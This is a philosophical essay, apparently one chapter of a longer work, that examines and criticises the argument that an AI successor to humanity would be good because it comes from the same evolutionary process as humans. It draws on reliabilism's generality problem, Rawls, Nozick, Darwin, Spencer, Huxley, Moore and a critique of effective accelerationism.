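People who agree on the facts about selection and breeding could still disagree about premise 4, because the same events belong to many processes. The same difficulty arises in epistemology for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to lead to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilists have said very little until they explain how to tell which process a belief comes from.

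Their main example is a woman named Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. A sequence of events caused her belief, from light reflecting off the tree to activity in her brain. That sequence happened only once, so it cannot tend to produce true beliefs. Only a type of process can do that, and Smith's process belongs to an unlimited number of types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of recognising a maple from the look of its leaves, which is more reliable still. Because she is looking through a window, it is also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable.

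Reliabilism doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified until someone specifies which type of process has to be reliable. This is called the generality problem. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for solving it "worse than bleak", and according to PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy, it is still undecided whether any proposed solution is satisfactory.

Premise 4 has the same gap. Take the series of events that led to the first *Homo sapiens* in Africa. All three descriptions in this table are true of it:

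| Description of the process | AI that firms build and select | AI that copies itself unsupervised, with variations | Some other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection among primates | Excluded | Excluded | Gorillas, baboons |
| Selection among things whose reproduction nobody directs | Mostly excluded | Included | Guinea worms, cancers |
| Any change through variation, inheritance and differential reproduction | Included | Included | Dogs, cancers, missiles |

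Premise 4 is false of every AI successor under the narrowest description of the process and true of all of them under the widest. A wide description also covers cancers and missiles. It covers cancers because, as Lewontin notes, a tumour is a case of natural selection among cells. Cells that divide faster than their neighbours pass on that tendency and crowd the others out. It covers missiles because engineers vary their designs, and armed forces order more of the ones that hit their targets. A still wider description, such as "the growth of complexity", would still cover both, since a modern missile is far more complex than a spear, and a tumour that begins as one cell can diversify into many different lines of cells.

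Boudry and Friederich observe that natural selection affects people less than it once did, because few children now die young in rich countries, families are small, and parents can test embryos for disease. Selection has not stopped, since some people still have more children than others. But if undirected selection were the process that mattered, as in the middle row, then as parents planned more, their children would come less and less from the process that produced humanity. Few people would think worse of the children for that, so a successor can fail to satisfy premise 4 and still be good.

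### Choosing a description

Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution to the generality problem. It must select process types by a general principle, give defensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and base those verdicts on the reliability of the process. They explain the need for a principle with an example from horse racing. Someone might claim that the "suitable type" of horse wins races, but name that type only after each race. The claim would never be wrong, but it wouldn't help anyone place a bet.

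A defender of premise 4 does much the same if he widens the description of the process until it includes AI and ignores what else it includes. He also has less to guide him than a reliabilist. Reliabilists can test a principle against thousands of beliefs that almost everyone would call justified or unjustified, but the same-process argument starts from one good outcome, the arrival of humans, which fits a very large number of descriptions.

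We could avoid an arbitrary choice by describing the process in complete detail, with every cause that contributed to the result. Conee and Feldman consider a version of this for beliefs. It picks out a single type, but one so narrow that a lucky guess from a distinctive feature looks as reliable as an expert's judgement. For human origins, the method would give a process that included every drought and every mating and happened only once. No successor could come from that process, not even one descended from humans.

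Another way would be to use whichever description best explains why humans arose. But the best explanation depends on what someone wants it for, as Conee and Feldman say of a similar proposal about beliefs. A doctor explaining backache will mention that people's ancestors began to walk upright, while a linguist is more likely to mention that they lived in groups and had a lot to communicate.

The reason for asking whether two things came from the same process can also help determine which description of the process is relevant. Someone who asks a baker whether two loaves were made by the same process probably wants to know whether they will taste alike, so the oven's temperature matters and the colour of the baker's apron does not. Someone who asks whether a successor comes from the same process as humans, to decide whether to welcome it, wants to know whether it will be good. The description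 should therefore include whatever made the human outcome good.

If the process that made humanity was good, Lewontin's conditions cannot be the only reason, since cancers meet them too. More plausible reasons are the long childhoods in which adults look after the young, the groups whose members have to rely on each other, and the languages in which people can tell each other what they think. An AI that learned from human writing would partly share the languages, but it would not have had a childhood and might never have to rely on anyone.

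This approach is an improvement because it treats premise 4 as a claim that can be investigated. But investigating it requires finding out what is good about humans and what produced those qualities. Anyone who knew this could look for the same qualities in the successor directly.

### From breeding to design

Sutton's division between an age of replication and an age of design counts against premise 4, but he could reply that there is no sharp line between the two. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who had a particular result in mind, then moved on to people who just kept their best animals, and only then to nature, which has no aims. This series can be read in reverse as a gradual passage from nature to design. But two things can differ greatly even when one gradually becomes the other, as when fresh river water becomes seawater that is too salty to drink.

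A better reply is that replication and design are stages of a single development, as a caterpillar and a moth are despite their differences. But the same genes direct the growth of both caterpillar and moth, and Sutton's ages have no such common cause. Gravity gathers dust into stars, selection shapes living things, and designers work from their understanding of what they are making.

The missing cause might be a general tendency of evolution towards intelligence. Boudry and Friederich note that many early predictions of machine evolution, and some recent ones, assumed such a tendency, but they regard the assumption as outdated. Natural selection can favour simplicity as easily as complexity. Tapeworms, for example, lost the gut their ancestors had because they absorb food that their hosts have already digested.

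The change from replication to design therefore weakens premise 4, but it could support a different argument that the successor would be good. Designers, unlike natural selection, can aim at a good result, as breeders of guide dogs do when they breed for patience and reliability. If the designers of an AI wanted it to be kind and knew how to make it so, people would have a reason to expect a kind successor. That reason would depend on the designers' aims and skill, so it would be just as strong if humans had come about differently.

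Sutton's claim that designers understand what they make is only partly true of the engineers who build AI systems today. Boudry and Friederich compare these engineers to breeders before modern genetics, who could choose which plants to breed but didn't know how inheritance worked. Potato breeders trying to improve the crop sometimes produced a poisonous variety.

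## Whether a good process makes its products good

The inheritance premise, that if a process made one outcome good then its later outcomes are good as well, can be read in two ways. Evolution might confer goodness on whatever it produces, as an election makes someone president. Or the fact that evolution produced humans might only be evidence that it tends to produce good things, as passing a driving test is good evidence that a person can drive but doesn't make them able to.

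If evolution makes whatever it produces good, nobody needs to examine the successor, but a defender of this view has to explain how a process could do that. A weaker view is that the fact that evolution produced humans is only evidence that the successor will be good. Its defender doesn't need that explanation, but has to count everything else evolution has produced as evidence too.

### When a procedure makes its result right

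Some procedures make their results right, at least in matters of justice. The political philosopher John Rawls distinguishes three kinds of procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1999).

The first is perfect procedural justice. Several people want to share a cake equally, so one of them cuts it and takes the last piece. He expects the others to leave him the smallest piece, so he makes all the pieces the same size. People know beforehand that equal shares are fair, and the procedure is sure to produce them.

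A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. Here too there is a standard for the right result, which is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no set of rules can guarantee it. The judge and jury may do everything properly and still send an innocent person to prison.

In pure procedural justice, there is no separate standard for the right result. If people make a series of fair bets, whatever amount of money each has at the end is fair because it came from fair bets. Nobody could have worked out in advance that Anna ought to finish with forty pounds and Ben with ten.

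Only a pure procedure, like the betting, can make its result good. People judge the cake-cutting and the trial by how often they lead to equal shares or correct verdicts. If evolution makes species good, it has to work like the betting, and there can be no standard for whether a species is good apart from the process that produced it.

Rawls attaches conditions to the betting. The players must join voluntarily, nobody may cheat, and each bet must have an expected gain of zero. The players must also actually make the bets, because fair bets could have produced almost any division of the money. Otherwise, a thief who emptied Anna's purse could defend the result by saying that she might have lost the same amount at dice.

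Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), applied a similar idea to whole economies. He held that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just. In his best-known example, people start with whatever division of wealth the reader thinks just. A million of them then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Everyone was entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, so Nozick thinks nobody can complain about the result.

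Nozick argued that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just, and many people find this persuasive. He compared just steps to valid steps in logic, which lead from truths only to further truths. A valid argument from a false premise can still have a false conclusion, and in the same way, honest trade in stolen goods does not make anyone their rightful owner. Rawls is more cautious. He thinks a society can leave the division of wealth to a procedure only if just institutions are in place around it, and even then only within a certain range of outcomes.

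### Rules, consent and fairness

Evolution meets one of the conditions on betting, since it actually took place. It is harder to see how it could meet the others.

Players can cheat in a game because it has rules they can break. Natural selection has regularities, but no organism can break them, so no way of succeeding counts as cheating. Cuckoos succeed by doing what would be cheating in a game. The female lays her egg in a reed warbler's nest, and when the chick hatches it pushes the warbler's own eggs over the side.

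Someone who consents to a risk has no complaint if he loses, as when a gambler knowingly bets his wages. But the moa never agreed to compete with people for New Zealand, and no human agreed to be born into a contest with other species.

Evolution also doesn't give competitors equal chances. A black eagle usually lays two eggs, and the chick that hatches first almost always pecks the second to death. Nothing makes up for the younger chick's disadvantage in hatching second.

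Evolution can lack justice without being unjust. Rawls holds that the natural distribution of talents is "neither just nor unjust", and that justice applies only to what institutions do about it. The same seems true of the eagles. The situation at the beginning of life, where Nozick's steps would have had to start, was also neither just nor unjust. Evolution therefore passes on neither justice nor guilt to its products, so humans are not tainted by the way their ancestors came to survive.

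Even a perfectly fair contest between species would not show that the winner was good, just as a fair raffle does not make a hamper of spoiled food a good prize. At most, fairness would mean that the losing species had no grounds for complaint.

The process that replaces humanity could include consent, which evolution lacks. If every person alive agreed, after a free and informed debate, to leave the world to a successor, each step of the handover might be just. Sutton's remark to Patel that change should be voluntary suggests he would want something like this. But then the agreement would justify the handover, however humans had come about. Unanimous agreement would also be difficult to get, because small children cannot give informed consent. And people can freely agree to things that turn out badly.

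### Forgeries and sand dunes

Outside politics, a thing's origin does sometimes seem to affect its worth. In *Faking Nature* (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot imagines a company that wants to mine the sands of a beach and promises to restore the area so well that nobody could tell the difference. Elliot argues that something would still be missing, because an area's value depends partly on how it came about. He compares the restored landscape to a forged painting. He also imagines treasuring a delicate carving until he learns that it is made from the bone of someone killed for the purpose. The carving looks the same, but it would be strange to go on treasuring it in the same way.

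Elliot makes a good case that judging a thing without regard to its origin leaves something out. But he claims only that origin is one source of value, not that a natural origin is enough to make a thing good. Smallpox arose naturally, and people were right to eradicate it.

His view is also a problem for anyone who hopes to welcome AI as humanity's successor. He values the original dunes for having formed without significant human interference. A successor designed by engineers would be more like the restored dunes, so if a natural origin confers value, the successor would have less of that value than humans do.

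### Which came first, the good process or the good humans?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. Anyone who says that the process that made humanity was good faces a similar choice. Either humans are good because the process made them, or people praise the process because it made humans.

In the process version of the argument, humans are good because evolution made them. But evolution might instead have produced an intelligent species that kept other animals alive to enjoy their pain. That species would then be just as good as humans, since it would have the same origin. Most people would say instead that evolution had gone badly. Praising evolution for making good things would also mean little, since anything it made would count as good.

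Alternatively, the process may be good because of what it produces. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston takes a view of this kind. He holds that calling the Earth valuable means that its evolving ecosystems can produce value and have long done so. He counts humans as a late and remarkable product, but not the first thing of value. This is a more natural way to praise evolution, but it means that humans must be good for some reason other than their origin, such as their capacity for love or understanding. A successor's origin would not settle whether it had these qualities.

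A process can be worthwhile in itself without making everything it produces good. People admire an honest search for a cure even when it fails, but such a search can also produce a drug that makes patients worse, and the honesty of the search is no reason to prescribe that drug. Trying out new forms of life might likewise be worthwhile whatever comes of it. A successor to humanity would then be good in one respect, as a further experiment, but that would not make it good overall.

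So evolution does not seem able to make a successor good, but its past results could still give us some reason to expect good ones in the future. If a goose has laid a golden egg, its owner has a reason to check the nest the next morning, even though the egg was valuable because of the gold and not because of the goose.

### The rest of evolution's record

Rolston supports this trust with an argument in *Disvalues in Nature*. He allows that a process without value might occasionally produce something valuable, but he thinks it would be anomalous if it did so at a high rate over a long time. This is reasonable. One good meal from a careless cook could be luck, but a year of good meals would need explaining. However, working out the rate requires counting the failures too, including those that people would rather not mention.

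Some of the products of natural selection troubled Charles Darwin. On 22 May 1860, he wrote to Asa Gray, a Harvard botanist who hoped to reconcile natural selection with belief in a benevolent God. Darwin admitted that he could not see the evidence of design and kindness that others saw everywhere. There seemed to him to be "too much misery in the world". He could not believe that a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created the Ichneumonidae, a family of wasps, to feed inside the living bodies of caterpillars, or had meant cats to play with mice.

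Many of these wasps lay their eggs inside a caterpillar. The larvae hatch and eat it from within, and in some species they leave the vital organs until last, which keeps the food fresh. This way of life is fairly common, and biologists have named several times as many species of ichneumon wasp as of mammals.

On the other hand, Darwin could not be content to think that the universe, and "especially the nature of man", came from brute force alone. He repeated the point about people's loftiest thoughts in his letter to Gray of 3 July 1860. He was inclined to believe in designed laws that left the details, good and bad, to chance, but he told Gray that this view did not satisfy him.

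Darwin was asking about a creator and the inheritance premise is about a process, but both inferences go from the products to whatever produced them. Darwin included the wasps as well as the people among those products, while the same-process argument is usually based on the people alone.

Premise 1 is that it is good that humans came to exist, so the comparable question is whether it is good that animals came to exist whose young must eat another animal alive. The wasp does nothing wrong by providing for her young, but that doesn't settle the question. If caterpillars feel nothing, there may be little harm in it. But screwworm maggots do much the same to deer and cattle, which certainly feel pain.

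### How bad is life in the wild?

In *Was Evolution Worth It?*, the philosopher Guy Kahane thinks that most wild animals probably do not enjoy their lives. If they did, a few gruesome parasites might not matter much. Most species, like the cod, have far more offspring than can survive, and in many species more than 90% die early from hunger, disease, cold or predators. An animal that starves after a few days has had little time to enjoy anything that could make up for its death. Natural selection does not make such deaths easier, because an animal's suffering while it dies does not affect how many young it leaves.

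There have also been mass extinctions. The one that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago wiped out about three-quarters of all species, and earlier ones were worse. Kahane concludes that by the time humans appeared, the history of life probably contained far more bad than good. Even if human lives have mostly been good, there have been very few of them compared with the quadrillions of animals that came before. Human achievements might count for much more than animal pleasures, but he doubts that they have outweighed so much pain, just as seeing *La Dolce Vita* would not make a life of constant suffering worth living.

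Some philosophers want to change the process itself. According to a review by Mullineaux (2023), *Wild Animal Ethics* proposes editing the genes of wild species so that they would eat differently and have fewer young. The book argues that people have a duty to intervene because suffering in nature is so widespread.

Others think this picture is too bleak. *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (Browning and Veit, 2023) argues that most predators kill quickly, often with a bite to the neck, because live prey might escape. Shock may also dull the pain. The explorer David Livingstone remembered feeling "dreamy" while a lion had hold of him. In experiments, rats that had been near a cat became less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reversed the effect. Even a 15-minute death is short compared with several years of life, which may include a good deal of eating, playing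 and lying in the sun.

This reply works best for animals that live long enough to have good days. It works less well for fish that starve within days of hatching, and these are far more numerous. Browning and Veit think that, without measurements of how wild animals feel, both sides are relying on intuition, and they do not claim to have settled the matter.

Theoretical work has not settled whether nature contains more suffering than enjoyment. Yew-Kwang Ng argued from an evolutionary model in 1995 that it probably does. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found a mistake in that model. The corrected model does not show which is greater.

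A more hopeful theory holds that intense suffering takes a lot of the body's resources to produce, so selection should reduce it wherever an animal cannot avoid the harm anyway. Lukas Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, replies that this argument fails for large categories of experience. Hunger may be an example. Even if most young birds starve in a hard winter, the few that survive will be those that hunger kept searching for food.

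Rolston's argument requires evolution's record to be reliably good. Nobody has shown that it is, though we can't be certain that the record is bad either.

Kahane partly defends evolution. As far as anyone knows, beings with feelings could not have come about any other way without a creator, so the alternative to all that suffering was a universe in which nothing mattered. He thinks people can regard the suffering as a necessary evil as long as things may still turn out well overall. But he finds it monstrous to be pleased with the process simply because it led to humans, and he suspects that nicer and cleverer beings could have evolved instead.

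This defence does not apply to a successor. The suffering was necessary because nobody was there to arrange anything better. People who build a successor can choose between designs or decide not to build one, so they cannot excuse a bad result by saying there was no other way.

### A species that approves of itself

A defender can reply that the successor would take humanity's place, so it should be compared with dominant species, meaning those with the power to shape the world for everyone else, rather than with wasps and fish. Evolution may produce good dominant species even if it also produces dreadful parasites. But this is one more choice about how to describe the process, and it leaves humans as the only case to use as evidence.

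A single case can still be informative. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there are two hypotheses about evolution, and each is equally likely to be true. On the first, 90% of the dominant species it produces are good. On the second, only 10% are. Let *r* be the probability of the first hypothesis. The chance that the next dominant species will be good is then:

$$P(\text{next is good}) = 0.9\,r + 0.1\,(1-r)$$

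At the start *r* is 0.5, so the chance is 50%. Now suppose that a reliable and independent judge, with no connection to humans, reports that they are good. This is nine times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second, so *r* changes:

$$r = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

The chance that the next dominant species is good rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. This large change from one observation depends on the assumption that evolution has a steady tendency one way or the other. If each dominant species were a separate coin toss, a good first result would not change the chance of a good second one. And if the same judge reported that an earlier dominant species had been bad, the two reports would cancel out and the chance would return to 50%.

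In reality, the judges are human. Suppose that any dominant species would approve of itself, whether or not it was good. Human approval of humans would then be equally likely on both hypotheses. If the probability of approval is *a*, the calculation becomes:

$$r = \frac{0.5 \times a}{0.5 \times a + 0.5 \times a} = 0.5$$

The chance that the next dominant species is good stays at 50%. Similarly, if a hundred novelists would all call their own novels good regardless of quality, you learn nothing about the novels by asking them.

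If humans would approve of themselves whether or not they were good, their approval is no evidence about what evolution tends to produce, though this doesn't show that humans are bad. Someone who is certain that humans are good will reply that they should reason from that fact, rather than from people's belief in it. In this example, they would be entitled to the full 82%. But if their certainty comes from the same self-approval that a bad species would feel, they have assumed that humans are good without independent evidence.

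A better reply is that humans do not automatically approve of humanity. Kahane points to pessimists about human life, from Schopenhauer to Benatar, and to some radical environmentalists who condemn humanity. People who do approve often give reasons that might not have been true, such as that humans look after their sick, so their approval may be some evidence that humanity is good.

How much it carries depends on whether a bad dominant species would approve of itself less often than a good one. This table uses the same invented hypotheses and shows what follows when a species does approve of itself:

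| How often a good species approves of itself | How often a bad species approves of itself | Chance that the next one is good |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 82% |
| 90% | 60% | 56% |
| 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 44% |

If bad species have noticeably more doubts about themselves than good ones, humans' approval of humanity is weak evidence in evolution's favour, raising the chance that evolution is good from 50% to 56%. The existence of pessimists doesn't establish that difference between species, because it shows only that some humans disapprove of humanity, not that more would if humanity were worse.

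Humanity's approval of itself might even be slight evidence that it is not good. Considerate people often worry that they have behaved badly, while bullies tend to think well of themselves. If the same is true of species, a good species would approve of itself less readily than a bad one, and the existence of people who are pessimistic about humanity would be some of the better evidence that humanity is good.

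People can judge other species with less bias in their own favour, though evolution may have shaped the standards they use. They admire a blackbird's song but feel horror at a screwworm, so their verdicts are mixed. A defender who has narrowed the question to dominant species can't use the favourable verdicts on species that aren't dominant, such as the blackbird.

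## Survival, fitness and cosmic direction as standards of goodness

The inheritance premise would be true if being good meant only surviving and spreading. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies of itself, so everything it favoured would be good, and displacing humans would show that a successor was better than they were. There would be no need to consider the screwworm or find an impartial judge of humanity. Few people have held this view in such a simple form, but several have come close. Some judge things by whether they last and spread, and others by whether they take the universe further in the direction it is already going.

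### Spencer's scale of conduct

Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", worked out a version of the view in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He defines conduct as acts adjusted to ends, and he ranks animals by how well they adjust their acts to their ends. A single-celled creature swims at random until it bumps into food or something swallows it, and most of its kind die within hours. A rotifer, slightly larger, can draw in food with whirling hairs and grip a surface with its tail, so it tends to live longer. An elephant can smell food from a distance, break branches and drive off attackers. People can do all this and also cook and build houses.

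Long life is not enough for a high rank, because an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while doing very little. Spencer therefore multiplies the length of a life by its breadth, meaning how much activity it contains:

$$\text{quantity of life} = \text{length} \times \text{breadth}$$

Spencer measures the quantity of life by multiplying its length by its breadth. To use invented figures, an oyster that lives for 20 years with a breadth of 1 has 20 units of life, and a cuttlefish that lives for 2 years with a breadth of 30 has 60. For Spencer, conduct is more evolved the more it adds to the quantity of life, first the animal's own, then its offspring's, and finally that of everyone around it. Including everyone else makes his view gentler than his reputation suggests. A hawk can feed her chicks only by killing other birds, so she sustains her offspring by shortening other lives. He concludes that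 conduct can become fully evolved only in permanently peaceful societies whose members help each other.

Spencer then takes "good" to mean well adjusted to an end, since a good knife cuts and a good umbrella keeps off the rain. The conduct that people call good, such as looking after one's health, raising children well and helping the sick, is the conduct he has already ranked as more evolved. He infers that more evolved conduct is better.

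Spencer saw that this assumes life is not a misfortune, since prolonging it would be wrong if it were. He thought optimists and pessimists agree on the test, which is whether life contains more agreeable feeling than disagreeable. That gives him a second standard, pleasure, which could conflict with the first, quantity of life. A successor that did a million things a second for a million years would have an enormous quantity of life by Spencer's multiplication, but no pleasure if it felt nothing.

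### The fittest and the best

In his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, Thomas Henry Huxley rejected the idea that evolution could guide conduct. Huxley, a biologist and Darwin's most famous defender, accepted the science of evolution.

Huxley starts from a bean, which grows into an elaborate plant and then withers, leaving only more beans. He sees the same rise and fall in stars and dynasties, and calls impermanence the most obvious feature of the cosmos. The process also produces pain, which he thinks increases with an animal's complexity and is greatest among people living in organised societies. The qualities that brought humans to the top, including cunning and ferocity, are ones that civilised people now call sins, punish as crimes and would gladly be rid of.

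Huxley suspected that the phrase "survival of the fittest" had misled people, because "fittest" suggests "best", which has a moral connotation. In nature, the fittest are only the ones that suit the conditions. He gave the example of another ice age. As the cold increased, the fittest plants would be smaller and humbler, until only lichens and the microscopic algae that turn snow red were left. It would be strange to conclude that lichens had become better than oaks. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* repeated the ice age example the following week.

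In *Evolution and ethics and other essays*, Huxley writes that the ethical progress of society depends on "combating" the cosmic process rather than imitating it. This probably overstates the conflict, because evolution produced some of the conduct that Huxley wanted people to use against it. He lists sociability among the qualities that helped humans succeed, and observes that wolves could not hunt in packs if they attacked each other during the chase.

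Huxley allowed that evolution might explain how people's good and evil tendencies both arose. If it explains both, it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Someone who wants to encourage kindness and discourage cruelty must already have some way of telling which is better. The Spectator agreed with Huxley that people should not copy nature, but complained that he had not made his own ethical assumptions fully clear. The complaint is fair, because he compared moral judgement to seeing that something is beautiful, which leaves a good deal unexplained.

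### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume had described the general difficulty 150 years earlier, in a short passage of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He noticed that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case, for example that God exists or that people behave in certain ways, and then switch without warning to what people ought to do. Hume points out that "ought" introduces something new, so these writers need to explain it and give a reason why it follows from statements of such a different kind, but he found that they usually did neither.

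An argument from the direction of the universe has the same gap:

1. The universe is developing towards greater intelligence.
2. So people ought to help it develop that way.

The second argument is valid if, and only if, it includes the premise that people ought to help the universe go wherever it is going. Anyone may adopt that premise, but no observation of the universe could support it.

Facts are still relevant to what people should do, given Hume's point. If a bridge is about to collapse, that is an excellent reason to keep off it, but only because people have reason not to fall into the river.

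In *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* (1986), the historian of science Robert Richards tried to close the gap Hume saw between facts and obligations. He argued that evolution has disposed humans to act for the good of their community, and that this is what people mean by acting morally. He concluded that humans are moral beings by nature and ought to act accordingly. He compared this "ought" to the one in saying that thunder ought to follow lightning. He replied to Hume's followers that every theory of ethics has to start somewhere, often from what thoughtful people judge to be right, and that people's judgements are facts too.

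His reply has some force, since nobody can go on justifying each starting point by an earlier one forever. The comparison with thunder is less convincing. When predicted thunder doesn't come, the only mistake is in the prediction, whereas a father who ought to feed his children and doesn't is himself at fault. Evolution may well support the prediction that most fathers will feed their children, but that prediction gives no grounds for blaming a father who lets them starve.

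Richards's theory would be little help to a successionist even if it worked. His standard of goodness is the good of the community, not survival, and he uses natural selection only to explain why people care about that good. If people ought to serve their community, they would have a duty to protect it from a successor that threatened it.

### Moore's open question

The most famous criticism of Spencer came from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) argued that Spencer's early chapters establish only that some kinds of conduct are more evolved than others, yet Spencer ends them by announcing that the more evolved conduct has gained "ethical sanction". Moore thought Spencer had missed the most important step, from "more evolved" to "better", because he was half inclined to treat the two as the same.

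Moore had a way of testing whether two expressions mean the same thing, the open-question argument. Applied to Spencer, it goes like this:

1. If "good" meant "more evolved", anyone who understood both expressions could see at once that whatever is more evolved is good. Asking whether it was good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.
2. But people who understand both expressions can still wonder whether something more evolved is good. The question is open.
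3. So "good" does not mean "more evolved".
4. So being good is not the same property as being more evolved.

In Moore's day, Europeans often took their displacement of the native peoples of North America as a sign that they were a higher race. Moore commented, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." Knowing who can kill whom still leaves open the question of which people, if either, is better, though many treated that question as closed.

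Moore recognised that Spencer's main view was instead that pleasure is the only ultimate good and that evolution tends to increase it. But Spencer also held that more life is better than less as long as life is pleasant on the whole, and the two claims conflict. Compare 100 animals that have 1 unit of pleasure each with 20 animals that have 10 units each. The larger group has 100 units in total and the smaller group has 200. If pleasure is the only good, the smaller group is better, so Spencer could prefer the larger one only by also valuing the quantity of life for its own sake.

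Moore also doubted that evolution has a permanent direction. Natural selection is a law in the sense that certain results always follow from certain conditions. The development of complex creatures from simple ones was a historical event that happened because conditions on Earth suited it for a time. In other conditions, the same law could lead back towards simpler creatures, or to the extinction of humanity.

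### Water and H₂O

Many philosophers now think that the open-question argument fails at its last step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore either did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property or thought that what was true of one was true of the other. The concept is what someone understands by the word "good", and the property is whatever good things have in common. Different concepts can refer to the same thing. "Water" does not mean "H₂O", and people who had long known both expressions could sensibly have wondered whether water was H₂O, but chemists found that it is.

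Goodness might similarly be a natural property that nobody could identify just by thinking about the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Moral Philosophy* sets out the steps of Moore's reasoning, and the disputed step is the inference that terms with different meanings must refer to different properties.

Moore used his open-question argument against the suggestion that good things are those that people desire to desire. In 1989 David Lewis read a paper defending a theory of that kind, and Pigden recalls in *Desiring to Desire* that Lewis introduced himself as "the person Moore warned you against". Moore still has defenders, including Shackel (2021), who reconstructs the argument in a form that he thinks holds up better against some of the usual objections.

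Even if Moore's critics are right that goodness could turn out to be a natural property, it would not follow that it is the property of lasting or spreading. Chemists identified water with H₂O because wherever they found one they found the other, and they would have given up the idea if they had kept finding water without hydrogen. Similarly, we can check whether the things that last and spread are the good ones without settling the argument about meaning.

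### A tumour, a prion, a tyranny and a kindness

Most cancers are an imperfect test of whether survival and spread make something good, because they die with the patient. But one cancer of dogs, canine transmissible venereal tumour, spreads when dogs mate, as living tumour cells pass into the new dog and grow there. Geneticists have traced these tumours to a single animal that lived several thousand years ago, and the cancer now affects dogs around the world. If survival and spread were the standard of goodness, this cancer would count as very good.

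A prion is a misfolded protein that causes normal proteins of the same kind to misfold. Prions cause mad cow disease in cattle and, in people, Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. They survive ordinary cooking and can remain infectious in soil for years. Because prions feel nothing, their success at spreading and surviving is not good even for them.

A tyranny can last for centuries. Sparta kept the people of Messenia as helots, labourers bound to the land, for about three hundred years. Plutarch reports that Spartan officials declared war on the helots every year so that any citizen could kill one without guilt. Several Greek writers admired Sparta for its stability. If lasting were the same as being good, the third century of this rule would have counted in Sparta's favour, even though it meant another hundred years of bondage for the helots.

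Suppose a nurse stays after her shift to sit with a dying man who has no visitors. He dies within the hour, and she never tells anyone she stayed. Her act was good, even though it left no copies and had hardly any effects.

A defender of the standard could answer that the nurse's act was good because it was an instance of kindness, which generally helps societies last. But cruelty has lasted just as long as kindness. And sitting with him would still be good if she were the last nurse on a planet whose sun was going to explode in a day.

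He might also say that three centuries is too short a test, since the Thebans did free Messenia in the end. That reply would make the standard very hard to use, because everything ends eventually. It also misidentifies what was wrong with Sparta. Keeping helots was wrong in every year the Spartans did it, long before anyone could have known it would stop.

The last possibility is to reject these judgements and insist that the tumour is good. That is consistent, but it makes the word "good" uninteresting, because saying that humanity's successor will be good would then mean only that it will be hard to eliminate.

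### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism began with a theory that relies on physics more than on biology. Guillaume Verdon and an ally who writes under the name bayeslord put it forward in 2022, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives the argument in outline:

1. Matter with a source of energy rearranges itself so that it captures more energy and preserves and copies itself. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
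2. The universe therefore makes futures more probable if matter in them captures more free energy and converts it into entropy. (Free energy is energy that can do work. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless.)
3. Evolution is a special case of this tendency. Intelligence is a faster version, since it helps organisms to find resources, and consciousness appears once there is enough intelligence.
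4. States and companies are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so it is a kind of intelligence too.
5. People should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up the growth of civilisation, with no special allegiance to biological life.

The first four steps describe the world and the fifth gives advice, so Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" lies between the fourth and the fifth. A change of wording makes the gap easy to miss. In the early steps, life converts free energy into entropy, but once the argument invokes the will of the universe, civilisation converts free energy into "utility". Utility sounds like something people would want, while entropy is something a bonfire produces, and the physics gives no reason to think that more entropy means more utility.

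The word "will" causes a similar problem, because people can obey or defy a will, but nobody can defy thermodynamics. An official who refuses permission for a new power station still obeys its laws, and her body gives off heat like everyone else's. If following the will of the universe means acting as physical laws allow, everyone always follows it. If people can fail to follow it, they need a reason to choose one course over another, and physical laws do not provide one because people obey them either way.

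A reader made the point with a story in a comment below the notes. A doctor declines to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, it is the will of the universe that the nitrogen and carbon in her body should feed younger living things. She would be right to find another doctor even if everything he told her about the chemistry of soil were accurate.

Verdon and bayeslord also predict that people will one day look back on a preference for the human form as they now look back on the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. The comparison is weak, because that belief was a factual claim that observation refuted, and someone can care especially about human beings without thinking that they are at the centre of anything. Sigal Samuel, in a May 2026 article for Vox, called for a new humanism to oppose the successionists.

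### What the physics claims

England's work builds on a result that the chemist Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s. Take a small system in surroundings at a constant temperature *T*, and compare the probability that it changes along a particular path with the probability that it goes back along the same path. If the change releases an amount of heat *Q*, then:

$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{backward})} = e^{Q/kT}$$

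Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The more heat a change releases, the less likely it is to undo itself.

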